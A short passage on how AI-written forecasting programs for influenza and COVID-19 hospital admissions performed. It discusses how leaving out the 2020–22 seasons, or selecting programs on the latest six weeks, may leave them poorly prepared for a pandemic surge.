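Influenza was a harder test for the AI-written programs than COVID-19. Influenza admissions peaked at 13.3 per 100,000 in December 2025, more than six times the COVID-19 peak that winter. The programs' success with influenza suggests that they can forecast admissions during a large wave, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast a wave caused by a coronavirus variant whose severity and immune escape are unknown.

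Developing models around calm seasons can also leave them less prepared for a surge. Delphi left the 2020–21 and 2021–22 seasons out of its models' training data because they were unusual. That is reasonable for forecasting an ordinary winter, but it removes the two waves most like the next emergency. Aygün and colleagues kept data from August 2020 onward, but in their season-long test they still chose programs by their performance in the latest six weeks. A program with intervals wide enough for another Omicron would usually score worse over those six weeks than one with narrower intervals. Developers could reduce this bias by also scoring candidates on the Delta and Omicron weeks, using the data available at the time.
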